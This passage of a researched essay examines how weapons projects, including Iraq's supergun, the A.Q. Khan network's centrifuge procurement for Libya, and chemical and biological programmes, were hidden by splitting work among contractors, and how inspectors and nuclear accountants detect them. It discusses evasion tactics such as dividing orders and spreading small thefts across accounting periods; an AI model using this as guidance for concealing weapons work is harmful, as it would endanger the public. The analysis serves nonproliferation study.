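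Iraq never completed a 1,000-millimetre gun. Inspectors found barrel sections and a recoil mechanism, and by November 1991 they had supervised the destruction of the assembled small gun, parts for both sizes and a tonne of propellant, according to Hansard (1991). In 1995 they learned that Iraq had also designed its own 600-millimetre gun, which suggests that it remained interested in the idea after Bull's death.

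Foreign contractors saw only tubes. A gun becomes obvious when it is assembled, and Iraq could do that on its own land, with its own soldiers keeping people away. An orchestrator without a country would have needed another place to assemble a barrel longer than an Olympic swimming pool.

### Did the disguise work?

The physical results suggest that the disguise worked. Forty-four of the 52 large tubes left Britain, and Iraq assembled and fired the small gun. The petrochemical story satisfied the DTI and the hauliers, and it was still persuasive after the seizure. On 23 April 1990, five days after Ridley had told the Commons that the tubes were for a gun, a Conservative MP complained that nobody had shown the House any proof. Artillery experts also had an unusual excuse for missing the large gun, because there was no record of earlier orders to compare it with. That excuse is weaker for the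 small gun, because battleships had carried guns of about that calibre for decades.

There is also good evidence that the disguise failed early and that the government wasted the warning. Some of it comes from Miller, who had reason to defend a major local employer and whose memory was imperfect. In April 1990 he said he had made his first offer "more than two years ago", but Scott dated the discussions to June 1988. Miller's most dramatic claim, in The Independent's *Supergun evidence withheld*, is that an intelligence officer listened to Bayliss's concerns and replied, "This confirms everything we know." Nobody else appears to have confirmed this remark, and it would show only that the officer knew something about SRC, not that he knew about a 156-metre gun.

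But Miller's memory is not the only evidence that Walter Somers warned the government. The Security Service wrote its note at the time, when no prosecution was expected and no one had a reputation to protect. Customs later charged Peter Mitchell, the managing director of Walter Somers, and Christopher Cowley, who had managed the project for SRC, but withdrew the charges that November. The Herald reported that Julian Bevan, the barrister advising Customs, thought a jury was unlikely to convict them because of the approaches to the two ministries in 1988.

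The disguise seems to have failed at Walter Somers and worked almost everywhere else. Timing may explain part of the difference. SRC had given Walter Somers no explanation when the firm became suspicious in June. The polyethylene story appears in the record a month later, with the Forgemasters enquiry, and neither Ridley's statement nor the published extracts from Scott mention a comparable warning from Forgemasters. A plausible civilian purpose probably did more to keep contractors quiet than dividing the order did. Dividing the order mattered more inside the DTI, where nobody connected Walter Somers's doubts with Forgemasters' much larger contract.

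Scott expected the officials of 1988 to write down what the firm said and pass it to colleagues, which would have taken a few hours. He did not expect them to guess that Iraq was building the largest gun in the world. Accepting Miller's offer to trace the tubes would not have taken much more work, and officials could have done it without first deciding whether the firm's suspicions were right. We don't know how many other odd enquiries about steel tubes reached them that summer, and they could not reasonably have blocked every one.

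## How did the Khan network get centrifuge parts from ordinary workshops?

Iraq's gun needed a few dozen enormous pieces of steel, which two British forges could supply. Around 2000, Libya placed an order that took far more organising, for 10,000 gas centrifuges of an advanced Pakistani type, each with about 100 different parts. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, put the total at about a million parts and calculated that the finished plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for more than ten nuclear weapons a year.

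Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor in the early 1970s. As Laufer recounts in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), he left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers, which he used to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. In the 1980s he reportedly began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed. He and a loose group of engineers and businessmen, known as the Khan network, went on to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Iran and North Korea received mostly second-hand Pakistani equipment or designs, according to *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Libya's order was much too large to fill that way, so the network had to find workshops that would make new parts.

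### A million parts from several countries

*Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (Albright and Hinderstein) reports that the first evidence from Libya pointed to about half a dozen key workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East. Turkish workshops assembled motors and power supplies. A Malaysian factory cut aluminium parts that stay still while the centrifuge spins, and a South African engineering firm built the pipework that carries uranium gas in and out of the machines. *Prepared Statement of Mr. David Albright* (2006), given to a congressional subcommittee, says that an "unsuspecting" Swiss company made another part, which then went to Turkey to have a motor fitted.

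Nearly everything passed through Dubai, where the network repackaged the goods and sent them on to Libya. Dubai's free-trade zone had few meaningful controls. A Dubai delivery address also looked ordinary to suppliers, because the city was a busy commercial center with many plausible customers.

Even with the work divided this widely, the network had more than one knowing participant. Albright gave Congress an estimate of 50 people actively involved. Somebody had to find each workshop, explain the drawings, check the quality of the parts and arrange the transport, and those jobs are hard to do well without knowing roughly what the parts are for.

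### The Malaysian factory

Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), whose parent company served the oil industry, had a factory near Kuala Lumpur with about 30 permanent staff. According to the fullest account, a press release by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai and Khan's chief lieutenant, brought SCOPE a one-off order worth about $3.4 million. The staff understood that the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. They made 14 kinds of part and sent them in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. Fourteen kinds out of about 100 is consistent with Albright and Hinderstein's figure that SCOPE supplied 15% of the parts meant for Libya.

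Tahir also placed a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, in the factory from April 2002. Tinner took back the drawings whenever the staff finished a part, and he erased the copies on the factory's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff believed him. This was reasonable, because many honest customers guard their designs, so such secrecy is only weak evidence of wrongdoing. The parts had already gone by the time Tinner left in October 2003, taking his computer's hard disk and his own personnel file, which is much harder to explain as commercial caution.

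When SCOPE's managers showed journalists around in February 2004, the factory manager, who had 15 years' experience with such machines, told the Taipei Times, "To me, they were just normal parts." A spokeswoman held up a lump of polished metal and said it could be an ashtray. She said the company did not check its clients or ask what its products were for, though it made sure its contracts protected it if a client turned out to be breaking the law. The company may have been sincere in saying it didn't know, because it had arranged its business so that it would not find out.

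The police showed photographs of the parts to experts at Malaysia's Atomic Energy Licensing Board and the country's nuclear research institute. The board replied that they "may be parts of many possible mechanical device or devices", and that nobody could tell what they were for without seeing a large part of the assembly. But American and European officials told reporters that the parts were highly sophisticated and had few uses outside uranium enrichment.

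The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The Malaysian experts had photographs and came from a country with no enrichment industry, while the American and European governments could ask people who had designed centrifuges. The useful opinions on Iraq's aluminium tubes also came from people who could compare the tubes with drawings of a real centrifuge and a real rocket. The board's answer is good evidence that a competent engineer could miss the purpose of SCOPE's parts, but weaker evidence that a centrifuge specialist would have missed it.

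The police list of parts from the last shipment includes exactly 2,208 of each of three different items, which suggests that someone was building about 2,200 copies of the same machine. SCOPE's staff could have worked that out from the quantities, though not from the parts' shapes. They could not have worked out what the machine was.

### The South African factory

The network's other well-documented workshop was Tradefin, an engineering company in Vanderbijlpark, outside Johannesburg. The Los Angeles Times article *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reconstructs the deal from court papers and police interviews. At a dinner in Dubai in late 1999, Tahir asked Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer living in South Africa, to find a firm that could make "certain pipe work systems". He said they were for a refinery in the United Arab Emirates and offered Wisser, who was in the middle of an expensive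 divorce, a commission of $1 million. Wisser later told the police, "I couldn't quite believe it, but left it at that."

Wisser took the job to Tradefin's owner, Johan Meyer, whom he knew from South Africa's nuclear programme, where Meyer had worked on uranium enrichment in the 1980s. Tahir refused to meet Meyer and insisted on passing messages through Wisser. The drawings came from Pakistan in a pile 18 inches high, and they were so poor that Wisser lent Meyer an engineer, Daniel Geiges, to improve them.

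Over three years, Tradefin built a two-storey steel system of pumps, valves and pipes in the factory to feed uranium gas to 1,000 centrifuges and collect the enriched product. In May 2003, two men who said they were Egyptian spent a week testing it. Meyer gave them a list of questions, including who the customer was, but got no answers. Tradefin then took the system apart and packed it into 11 freight containers. The head of South Africa's counter-proliferation office estimated that it weighed 200 tons and was worth about $33 million.

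Police raided the factory in September 2004 and charged Meyer, who agreed to give evidence in return for having the charges dropped. He admitted in a sworn statement that he had known the system was for a nuclear plant, but his lawyer said he had not known it was for Libya. Wisser, however, told German police that shortly after the inspection in 2003, an "alarmed" Meyer had told him that a payment had come from Libya.

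### Loose parts and assembled systems

Both workshops served the same customer and dealt, directly or indirectly, with the same middleman, who told each a story about oil. The story convinced SCOPE but not Tradefin. One reason is that SCOPE made loose parts, while Tradefin made a working system. A metal ring could belong to thousands of different machines, but a ring joined to a casing, a motor and a rotor could belong to far fewer, and each further connection rules out more. Each of Tradefin's pipes might have gone into a dairy, but few plants other than enrichment plants need to deliver gas to 1,000 identical machines and collect it again in two streams.

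The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of assembly, because Meyer was also an expert. A man who had worked in an enrichment programme might have recognised some of SCOPE's parts, and SCOPE's machinists might have built Tradefin's pipework without suspecting anything. Two other groups of observers help to separate the effects of assembly and expertise. The Malaysian nuclear officials had some relevant training but saw only loose parts, which they could not identify. Visitors to Tradefin could see the whole system, since Meyer built it in an open area of his factory. No visitor is on record as having raised the alarm, though there is no other evidence of what they made of it. Assembly seems to make a project much easier to recognise for someone who knows what to look for, but not much easier for anyone else.

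An orchestrator can therefore keep most contractors ignorant by giving them small pieces, but someone has to fit the pieces together. The network planned to leave as much of this assembly as possible to Libya, where the government would control who saw it. But Tradefin had to assemble and test its pipework before anyone could be confident that it worked, and the people most capable of building such a system had experience of enrichment. The network chose a contractor who was likely to understand the job and was willing to do it anyway.

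### Who knew what

People in the network ranged from those who knew nothing to those who knew the whole plan, with several awkward cases in between.

| Participant | What they probably knew | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The Swiss company | Nothing about centrifuges | Albright calls it unsuspecting |
| SCOPE's machinists | Nothing about centrifuges | Police findings and the manager's account |
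| SCOPE's managers and owners | Disputed | Police report against later US sanctions |
| Gerhard Wisser | That the refinery story was doubtful, and probably more | His own statement and his nuclear experience |
| Johan Meyer | That it was for an enrichment plant; accounts differ on whether he learned whose | His sworn statement, and what his lawyer and Wisser said |
| Urs Tinner and Tahir | That the parts were for Libyan centrifuges | Malaysian police report |
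| Khan | The whole project | His dealings with Libya |

Wisser is a good example of the wilful ignorance that Krook describes. He and Geiges told the authorities they had thought the equipment was for a water purification plant, though Tahir had told Wisser a different story at dinner. A magistrate said the explanation lacked "the ring of truth".

The most important dispute is about who at SCOPE knew what the parts were for. The Malaysian police concluded that its management had been deceived, and Fox News' *Police* summarises their finding as saying that only Tahir and Tinner knew the true purpose. There are good reasons to doubt that so few people knew.

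Tahir was the main source for the police report, according to a summary by OODA Loop. He had business friends to protect, and he was unreliable on at least one subject, South Africa. The report repeats a claim that a German member of the network tried to obtain pipes from South Africa and failed. When the police published this in February 2004, Tradefin's 200 tons of pipework had been in containers for months. Tahir may have meant some other pipes, but the Los Angeles Times notes that he did not disclose the network's South African branch.

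The police were also investigating a politically sensitive company. The biggest shareholder in SCOPE's parent was an investment firm owned by the Malaysian prime minister's son. Fox News reports that Tahir was a director of that firm from December 2000 until early 2003, so he was more than an outside customer. SCOPE was also not quite an ordinary workshop. According to the police account in the Taipei Times, the company built the factory to fill Tahir's order, and Tinner chose and installed many of the machines.

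Documents that emerged later contradict parts of the police report, which said that the factory's aluminium was not subject to export controls. In 2010 Albright's research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, published some of the supplier's paperwork as *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles*. It includes an invoice, addressed to Tinner at SCOPE, for some material that is on international control lists. According to the institute, another Malaysian company near SCOPE, which the police report does not mention, used this material to make rotors for an older type of centrifuge.

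The US government evidently thought that more people knew. The State Department's *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009) named two Malaysians among those who had contributed "materially and with requisite knowledge" to a nuclear weapons effort. The Institute for Science and International Security describes one of them as affiliated with SCOPE and involved in buying its aluminium. The department's *Lifting of Sanctions on Person* (2011) ended the sanctions against the other man. Neither notice gives evidence or reasons, so they deserve less weight than a court's findings. The 2009 notice also sanctioned Tradefin as a company but did not mention SCOPE.

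In 2005 Albright and Hinderstein wrote that SCOPE's owners "seemed unaware" of what the network was doing, but they cited the Malaysian police report for this, so their opinion is not independent support for it. They also thought that many suppliers did not know the real purpose of their work, and that the network looked for countries whose firms would be "oblivious or indifferent". SCOPE probably had both kinds of people. It seems very likely that the machinists knew nothing, but it is much less certain that nobody in the company except the foreign consultant knew anything.

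### The parts that never arrived

When Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, it had received many parts for the advanced centrifuges, but not a full set for even one. Albright and Hinderstein single out the missing rotor tubes (the cylinders that spin) and bellows (flexible joints in the rotor).

The network had tried to get rotors made, and in late 2000 a Dubai company sent Tradefin a specialised lathe to make them. Meyer's lawyer said that Tradefin dropped this part of the contract because it could not get the necessary steel in South Africa, and the lathe went back to Dubai a year later. American investigators later found it in Libya. The network was equipping a large workshop there, and Albright and Hinderstein suspect that Libya would have had to make for itself whatever the network failed to supply.

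The easy parts came first because orders for them looked ordinary. A casing only has to stay still and keep the air out, and many machines have casings. A rotor spins so fast that it is close to breaking apart, so it has to be unusually strong, light and well balanced. Very few civilian machines need parts with that combination of properties, so an order for rotors is hard to pass off as civilian.

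People who can make such a part also tend to be able to recognise it. A machinist can cut a simple ring from a drawing, but making a rotor takes *tacit knowledge*, meaning skill that is learned by practice and hard to pass on in writing. The people who have it mostly acquired it in aerospace, enrichment or similar work. The parts also need the right finish. One of the two sample machines that Pakistan sent Libya in 2000 was useless for enrichment because it lacked the surface coating that protects it from uranium gas.

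Even so, specialised parts are not impossible to obtain. If the Institute for Science and International Security is right, the rotors for the older type of centrifuge came from an ordinary Malaysian company. Tradefin was held back by a shortage of steel, not by a suspicious supplier. The programme also ended before the network had finished. HeraldNet's *Pieces missing from Libya’s nuclear program* (2004) reports that the IAEA could not account for some of the technology Libya had ordered, so a few of the missing items may have existed somewhere.

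Experts disagree about how close Libya came to a working enrichment plant. Albright and Hinderstein thought it could have assembled one in about four or five years if nobody had exposed the network. According to RUSI's more doubtful commentary, much of the equipment barely left its packing crates, and other writers blame this on Libya's lack of expertise and of a state capable of absorbing the equipment. Libya had paid between $100 million and $200 million and had no working plant, but it also had little industry of its own. Iran bought designs and sample machines from the same network and went on to build thousands of centrifuges.

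### How the network was found

Intelligence agencies had been interested in Khan for almost 30 years. Dutch officials began watching him in the early 1970s, and Laufer writes that the Americans twice persuaded them not to arrest him, so that they could learn more. By 2000, according to Albright and Hinderstein, US intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network. In another report summarised by OODA Loop, American officials later said that the CIA had infiltrated SCOPE and satellites had tracked its last shipment to Dubai.

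Tinner may have been one of the CIA's sources. Some reports date his work for the agency to 2000 or 2001, while Swiss prosecutors put the start of any formal relationship in 2003. The Institute for Science and International Security leans towards the later date, because in March 2002 he was still taking care that the aluminium was good enough for centrifuges. If he did become an informant, he could do so because he knew what the parts were for. SCOPE's machinists did not, but however the work was divided, the network needed someone at the factory who did, and that gave the CIA a person worth recruiting.

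On 4 October 2003 the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship sailing from Dubai to Libya, made an unplanned stop at Taranto in southern Italy. According to RUSI's commentary, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the five containers they wanted. The containers held thousands of centrifuge parts in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo on them. The seizure gave the American and British governments physical proof that they could show Libya and Pakistan without revealing their sources. Libya gave up its programme in December, and Khan confessed on television the following February.

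Even this very successful operation missed a good deal. The same ship was carrying centrifuge parts from Turkey, including the motor housings that the unsuspecting Swiss company had made. The agencies did not know about these parts, which went on to Libya. Another container of parts turned up there in March 2004, and the Libyans reported it themselves. Tradefin was discovered only after American investigators in Libya found the lathe and a trail of shipping records. When South African police first investigated the company, they found only that it had imported a lathe and sent it back. The finished system was in the factory at the time, and Wisser was urging Meyer to melt it down.

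Libya received drawings for a nuclear warhead in late 2001 or early 2002, when the Americans had already penetrated the network and were still watching it. The Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005) reports that the drawings were more complete than officials had previously disclosed, which raised new concerns about the policy of waiting. Acting earlier would have stopped some sales but might have left more of the network in business.

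The police, Albright and Hinderstein, and RUSI all credit intelligence agencies with the discovery, and none mentions a tip from a supplier. SCOPE raised no alarm because its staff did not understand what they were making, and better training might not have helped much if the licensing board was right about the parts. Meyer understood the job but kept quiet because he wanted the contract. A system that relies on suppliers to raise the alarm needs contractors who can recognise such a job and are willing to lose it. Contractors are more likely to recognise a specialised part, but they may also be paid more to make it.

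Albright nevertheless regards companies as the first line of defence. In *Nuclear Black Markets*, his 2007 testimony to Congress, he complained that many of them did too little, but accepted that few had the resources to check every trading company that approached them with a believable story. He wanted intelligence agencies to cooperate more closely with business. This seems right for a firm like SCOPE, which could have learned far more from a warning about Tahir than from inspecting the parts again. Closer cooperation would also make refusals more useful. Khan once joked to a German journalist that if a supplier turned him down, he simply asked a friend to get the item. A firm that refuses a suspicious order without telling anyone protects itself but leaves the buyer free to try another supplier.

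## How do nuclear, chemical and biological weapons compare in the amounts and equipment they need?

The weight of the finished material is a poor guide to how easily a weapons project could pass as civilian. The IAEA plans its inspections around "significant quantities" of fissile material, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Libya ordered a million centrifuge parts to make a product that one person could lift. A chemical arsenal for an army weighs hundreds of tons, but most of the equipment for making it could belong to an ordinary chemical company.

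The Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) is the classic comparison of the three kinds of weapon. It accompanies the agency's technical study of how states make them. Congress closed the agency in 1995, so it never revised either report, and some of its judgements are out of date. Both reports are mainly about governments, which have land, staff and time that a private orchestrator may lack.

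### How much material is involved

IAEA inspectors plan around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the agency can no longer rule out that somebody could make a nuclear explosive. It allows for material lost in manufacturing, and the agency warns against confusing it with a critical mass. For natural uranium it is 10 tonnes, which gives an idea of how much raw material a state has to process for each small batch of bomb material.

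The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a chemical arsenal with substantial military value would amount to hundreds of tons. Later declarations by states suggest that this was the right order of magnitude, though some had far more. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Removal of all declared chemicals from Syria a major achievement*, 2014). The OPCW (2023), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, has verified the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes from all the countries that declared stocks.

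Libya looks like an exception only if we count just its Category 1 weapons, which are based on the chemicals that the treaty restricts most tightly. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armaments, reports that Libya had about 26 tonnes in that category. SIPRI's figures also imply that Libya had declared about 1,400 tonnes in Category 2, which covers weapons based on other chemicals, so an inspector looking for the whole project would have had much more to find.

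An army might want hundreds of tons for a war. A group planning a single attack on civilians would need much less, so a search for arsenal-sized quantities could miss the smaller amount.

Biological weapons are the hardest to judge by weight. The Office of Technology Assessment considered that even a few kilograms could matter militarily, and that a state would not need a large stockpile because it could produce the material shortly before using it. Inspectors would therefore learn very little from finding no stockpile.

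### What happens if half the material is missing

If police seize half the material from an attacker who had just enough for one nuclear bomb, they prevent the nuclear explosion. A chain reaction continues only if each splitting atom causes, on average, at least one more to split. A small piece of material has a large surface area for its volume, so too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out.

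If police seize half of a chemical agent, they prevent roughly half the harm, because twice as much poison, spread equally well, reaches about twice as many people. This is only approximate, since some people run away, put on masks or happen to be indoors. The same rule applies to biological agents that infect people but do not pass between them, though the amounts are far smaller.

If the agent was contagious, seizing half of it may achieve almost nothing. If each case led to two more, one initial case would lead to about a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection. Two initial cases would reach that number just one round sooner. Even if the police seized 99% of the material and so prevented 99 of every 100 initial infections, they would delay the outbreak by less than seven rounds.

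This happens only if each case leads to more than one other. If each case leads to half a case on average, 100 initial infections produce 50 more, then 25, and so on, for a total of about 200. Halving the number of initial infections would halve the total, just as with a poison. Real outbreaks are less regular, because a very small one may die out by luck and people who hear about a disease start to avoid each other.

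The COVID-19 pandemic killed millions of people, far more than the threshold for mass harm, yet it involved very little material. Sender, Bar-On and colleagues (2021), in *The total number and mass of SARS-CoV-2 virions*, estimated that all the virus in every infected person in the world at one time weighed between 100 grams and 10 kilograms. Even the higher figure is about one seven-millionth of the weight of the chemical weapons that countries have declared and destroyed.

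The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the biological agents usually considered for warfare were not contagious, because an epidemic might spread too slowly to affect a battle and could return to the attacker or reach its allies. Japan's biological attacks on China during the Second World War also made thousands of its own soldiers ill. The agency added that a terrorist might not care about these drawbacks. The likelihood of an attack with a contagious agent depends on whether anyone can obtain one that spreads well and on how quickly doctors and governments respond, not on the weight of the material.

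### The imaginary attacks on cities

The best-known numbers in the Office of Technology Assessment's comparison are estimates of how many people a single attack on a city would kill.

| Imaginary attack | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| One aircraft with a chemical weapon | A few hundred to about 8,000 |
| One atomic bomb of roughly Hiroshima size | About 23,000 to 80,000 |
| One aircraft with a biological weapon | About 130,000 to 3 million |
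| One hydrogen bomb | About 570,000 to 1.9 million |

For each attack, the agency estimated the area in which most people would die and multiplied it by a population density of 3,000 to 10,000 people per square kilometre. For the atomic bomb, that area was 7.8 square kilometres, which gives the range in the table. The bomb's upper figure is between three and four times its lower one, only because the density varies. For chemical and biological weapons, the upper figure is more than 20 times the lower one, because the result also depends heavily on the circumstances of the attack.

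Only the upper end of the range for chemical weapons reaches thousands of deaths. The agency doubted whether they belonged among weapons of "mass destruction" and noted that in some battles they might be no more effective than the same weight of ordinary explosives.

The agency admitted that its estimates rested on "somewhat arbitrary assumptions". It assumed that the attacker has a working weapon, gets it to the city and spreads its contents very efficiently, and that the people there have no protection. These assumptions are reasonable for comparing weapons, but they leave out most of the ways an attack can fail. The figures also look firmer when others repeat them. For example, Brookings' *Comparing Lethal Areas of Chemical, Biological, and Nuclear Weapons*, a one-page summary, gives a single range each for chemical and biological weapons and omits the caveat about arbitrary assumptions.

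Chemical attacks have usually killed a small share of the people they injured. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, gas caused more than a quarter of American casualties in the First World War, but only about 2% of the gas casualties died. Iraq's chemical weapons caused some 50,000 Iranian casualties in the 1980s, less than 5% of the war's total. Although Iraq had an army, an air force and years of practice, it apparently learned to use the weapons effectively only by 1986. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and its own chemists, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people.

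Official assessments differ on how hard a mass attack would be without a state's help. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that causing large numbers of casualties with biological agents would not be difficult if the attacker did not care where the agents spread. But GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (1999), testimony from the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, found that most terrorists without a state sponsor would face serious technical obstacles to causing at least 1,000 deaths or illnesses. The experts GAO consulted said that most chemical weapons and nearly all biological ones required specialised knowledge to make them and to improvise a way of delivering them.

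The record so far fits GAO's view better, but it is limited because few groups have seriously tried. The testimony is also 27 years old, and its argument relied partly on a shortage of knowledge, which could ease much faster than a shortage of enriched uranium.

### Equipment, staff and money

The Office of Technology Assessment's cost estimates, in 1993 dollars, roughly indicate how much industry each weapon requires. A large biological arsenal might cost less than $10 million and a chemical one tens of millions. The cheapest nuclear programme, producing one bomb a year, would cost about $200 million if the country worked openly and faced no international controls. A larger secret programme could cost 10 to 50 times as much and might still fail or be discovered. Iraq spent many billions of dollars on its programme, partly on duplicate facilities and secrecy.

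An orchestrator could avoid most of this expense by buying or stealing fissile material. The agency thought that a black-market purchase could be many times cheaper than production, and therefore regarded such sales as one of the greatest dangers of the time. A buyer would need no enrichment plant and so would avoid the signs that one gives off. The purchase itself would still be a telltale step. The agency knew of no reliable evidence that anyone had smuggled a militarily significant quantity out of the former Soviet Union.

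The weapons also differ in the people they need. A nuclear programme requires many kinds of specialist and someone who can make their work fit together, a role that Khan's network roughly filled for Libya. The agency considered chemists, chemical engineers and industrial microbiologists to be widely available. People with that general training are, but GAO's experts were describing a narrower skill, which someone could lack even after a whole career in a pharmaceutical factory.

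Equipment for producing fissile material has fewer civilian uses than equipment for making chemical or biological weapons, but this is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Iraq used an enrichment method whose equipment a country could build from ordinary multi-purpose parts, and Western intelligence agencies did not detect that effort before the Gulf War. The Office of Technology Assessment also predicted that gas centrifuges would become more attractive to would-be nuclear powers and that centrifuge plants would be hard to detect from a distance. Khan's sales to Iran and Libya bore out the first prediction.

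Its view of biotechnology is more out of date. In 1993 the agency found some reassurance in the industry being "still in its infancy", because a secret weapons site would have relatively few legitimate sites to hide among. The industry has since grown enormously. By 2000 regulators had approved more than 125 genetically engineered drugs (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023, *Dual Use Deception*), and gene editing has brought in many more users. An order for a fermenter is therefore weaker evidence of a weapon than it was in 1993, even if the number of weapons programmes has stayed the same.

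### Why an undeclared nuclear plant is suspicious and a chemical plant is not

Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 kinds of weapons technology and rated nuclear, chemical and biological technology as equally hard to identify as military or civilian, because the civilian version of each closely resembles the military one. They quote a 1957 CIA estimate that a country with large civilian reactors and processing plants would need "relatively little investment" to begin a weapons programme.

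Chemical technology is used much more widely than nuclear technology, which has few uses beyond producing electricity, explosives and radioactive isotopes. The chemical industry makes more than 70,000 substances. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that civilian chemical plants were hundreds of times more numerous than nuclear facilities, so inspectors who could visit every nuclear site in a year would need centuries to visit every chemical plant at the same pace.

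Nuclear sites are few, so governments can list them and let inspectors in. A secret site is then suspicious because it is missing from the list, whatever its equipment looks like. The agency therefore treated an undeclared nuclear plant as probable evidence of a weapons programme in most countries, but would not infer intent from what a chemical plant could make.

The treaties reflect the same difference. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted nuclear inspections because a visitor to a reactor learns little about the rest of a country's industry or armed forces. Chemical companies were more reluctant but eventually accepted inspections, partly because governments already regulated them closely and their mature technology held few valuable secrets. Biotechnology companies had much more to lose and strongly opposed inspections. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspection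 system, and negotiations to add one failed in the early 2000s. The Soviet Union signed that treaty but secretly kept investing in biological weapons.

| Route | Total amount | Overlap with civilian work | Clearest sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235, the IAEA's significant quantities | Ordinary machine tools, but few civilian plants that can produce fissile material | Fissile material in private hands, or an undeclared plant that handles it |
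| Chemical | Hundreds of tons for a military arsenal, much less for one attack | Most of the equipment and many of the materials, in a very large industry | The agent itself in a sample from the plant |
| Biological | Kilograms or less, and a poor guide to harm if the agent is contagious | Nearly all the equipment, and much of the research | No reliable outward sign; usually someone inside who talks |

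These signs are useful only to someone close enough to see them. Inspectors have to find an undeclared nuclear plant before it becomes damning evidence, and chemical samples have to come from inside the right building. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that weaker signs from many sources, taken together, could also strongly suggest chemical weapons production, just as the four odd features of an order are more telling when combined.

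For biological weapons, the agency could find no sign that clearly separated early work on an attack from work on a vaccine. It emphasized spies, defectors and whistle-blowers, and suggested that excessive secrecy might be a clue. Secrecy is a weak clue in an industry full of trade secrets, as SCOPE's staff found when Tinner took away the drawings. Whistle-blowers are more promising, but only someone who understands the project can expose it. An organizer who keeps contractors from understanding the project therefore removes many of the people detection would most depend on, and a biological project may be small enough to need very few others.

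## Which signs of scale remain however the work is divided?

An enrichment plant or an army's chemical arsenal has a large aggregate signature, which includes the floor space, money, material and energy it uses and the waste it produces. Dividing the work among more contractors can make that signature larger. A biological project may be too small to have much of an aggregate signature.

Suppose a project needs 600 metal castings, and a foundry usually spoils five while learning to make a new part. One foundry would pour 605 castings. Twenty foundries making 30 good ones each would pour 700 in total and need twenty moulds instead of one. Secrecy also adds costs. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, it was one reason Iraq's nuclear programme cost 10 to 20 times as much as a minimal one.

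Splitting a project among many sites can hide its total scale without reducing it. Twenty small foundries give off at least as much heat as one large foundry, but the heat is spread across twenty towns, where each foundry looks ordinary. A defender who can add up the parts still needs an expected total for comparison, and nobody knows how many castings a country ought to buy in a year. Nuclear plants are unusual in having such a figure, because their operators are supposed to know how much uranium or plutonium they have.

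### Sixteen small thefts

Nuclear accountants take a plant's stock of nuclear material at the start of a period, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what remains at the end. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is rarely exactly zero, even when no material has been diverted, because no weighing or chemical analysis is perfect.

Suppose a thief takes a total amount M in n equal parts, one in each accounting period, and each period's balance has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. An inspector who looks at one period must detect a loss of M/n against an error of σ. If the inspector adds up all the periods, the total loss is M, but the standard error is only σ√n because the errors partly cancel. The loss is therefore √n times larger relative to the error than it is in a single period.

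The table shows what happens if the thief takes 16 units over 16 periods and σ is 2.

| | One period | All 16 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Material taken | 1 | 16 |
| Standard error | 2 | 8 |
| Loss in standard errors | 0.5 | 2 |
| Chance that an honest plant shows a loss this large | about 31% | about 2% |

An apparent loss of half a standard error is too small to justify an accusation. A loss of two standard errors justifies a closer look but not an arrest, since about 23 of every 1,000 honest plants would show at least that much by chance, and thieves may be much rarer than that. An inspector who investigated only at two standard errors or more would also miss this thief half the time, because random error is as likely to shrink the apparent loss as to enlarge it. Judging each period separately, with the same overall rate of false alarms, would catch the thief only about one time in ten.

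Spreading out the theft weakens the evidence. If the thief had taken all 16 units in one period, the loss would have been eight standard errors. The sum also takes time to accumulate, and by the sixteenth period the material is gone. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* explains that no test can be both the most sensitive and the quickest, and therefore compares the common tests by the average number of accounting periods they take to raise an alarm.

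Errors in real plants are not fully independent, and some cancel especially well. If a stocktake at the end of March comes out too low, March's loss looks too big and April's looks too small by the same amount, so the mistake disappears from the total. But a scale that always under-weighs the outgoing product by one unit per period would make an honest plant look exactly like the thief's, and one that over-weighs it by the same amount would hide the theft completely. Adding more periods doesn't help, because a shared error grows as fast as the loss. *Smoothing and Time Series Modeling of Nuclear Material Accounting Data* (Burr and Hamada, 2014) develops a test for slow thefts, one version of which can be only as good as its estimate of how the errors in different periods are related.

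Somebody also has to hold all the records. If each of sixteen inspectors had the records for only one period, each would see an unremarkable balance, just as each of the four shop owners saw one odd order. The accounts also cover only material that a country has declared.

### Iraq's growth medium

No international body keeps accounts of this kind for biology, but inspectors from the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) put together a rough version for Iraq. The Security Council set up UNSCOM after the 1991 Gulf War to oversee the removal of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Among other things, the inspectors counted growth medium, the food in which laboratories grow bacteria.

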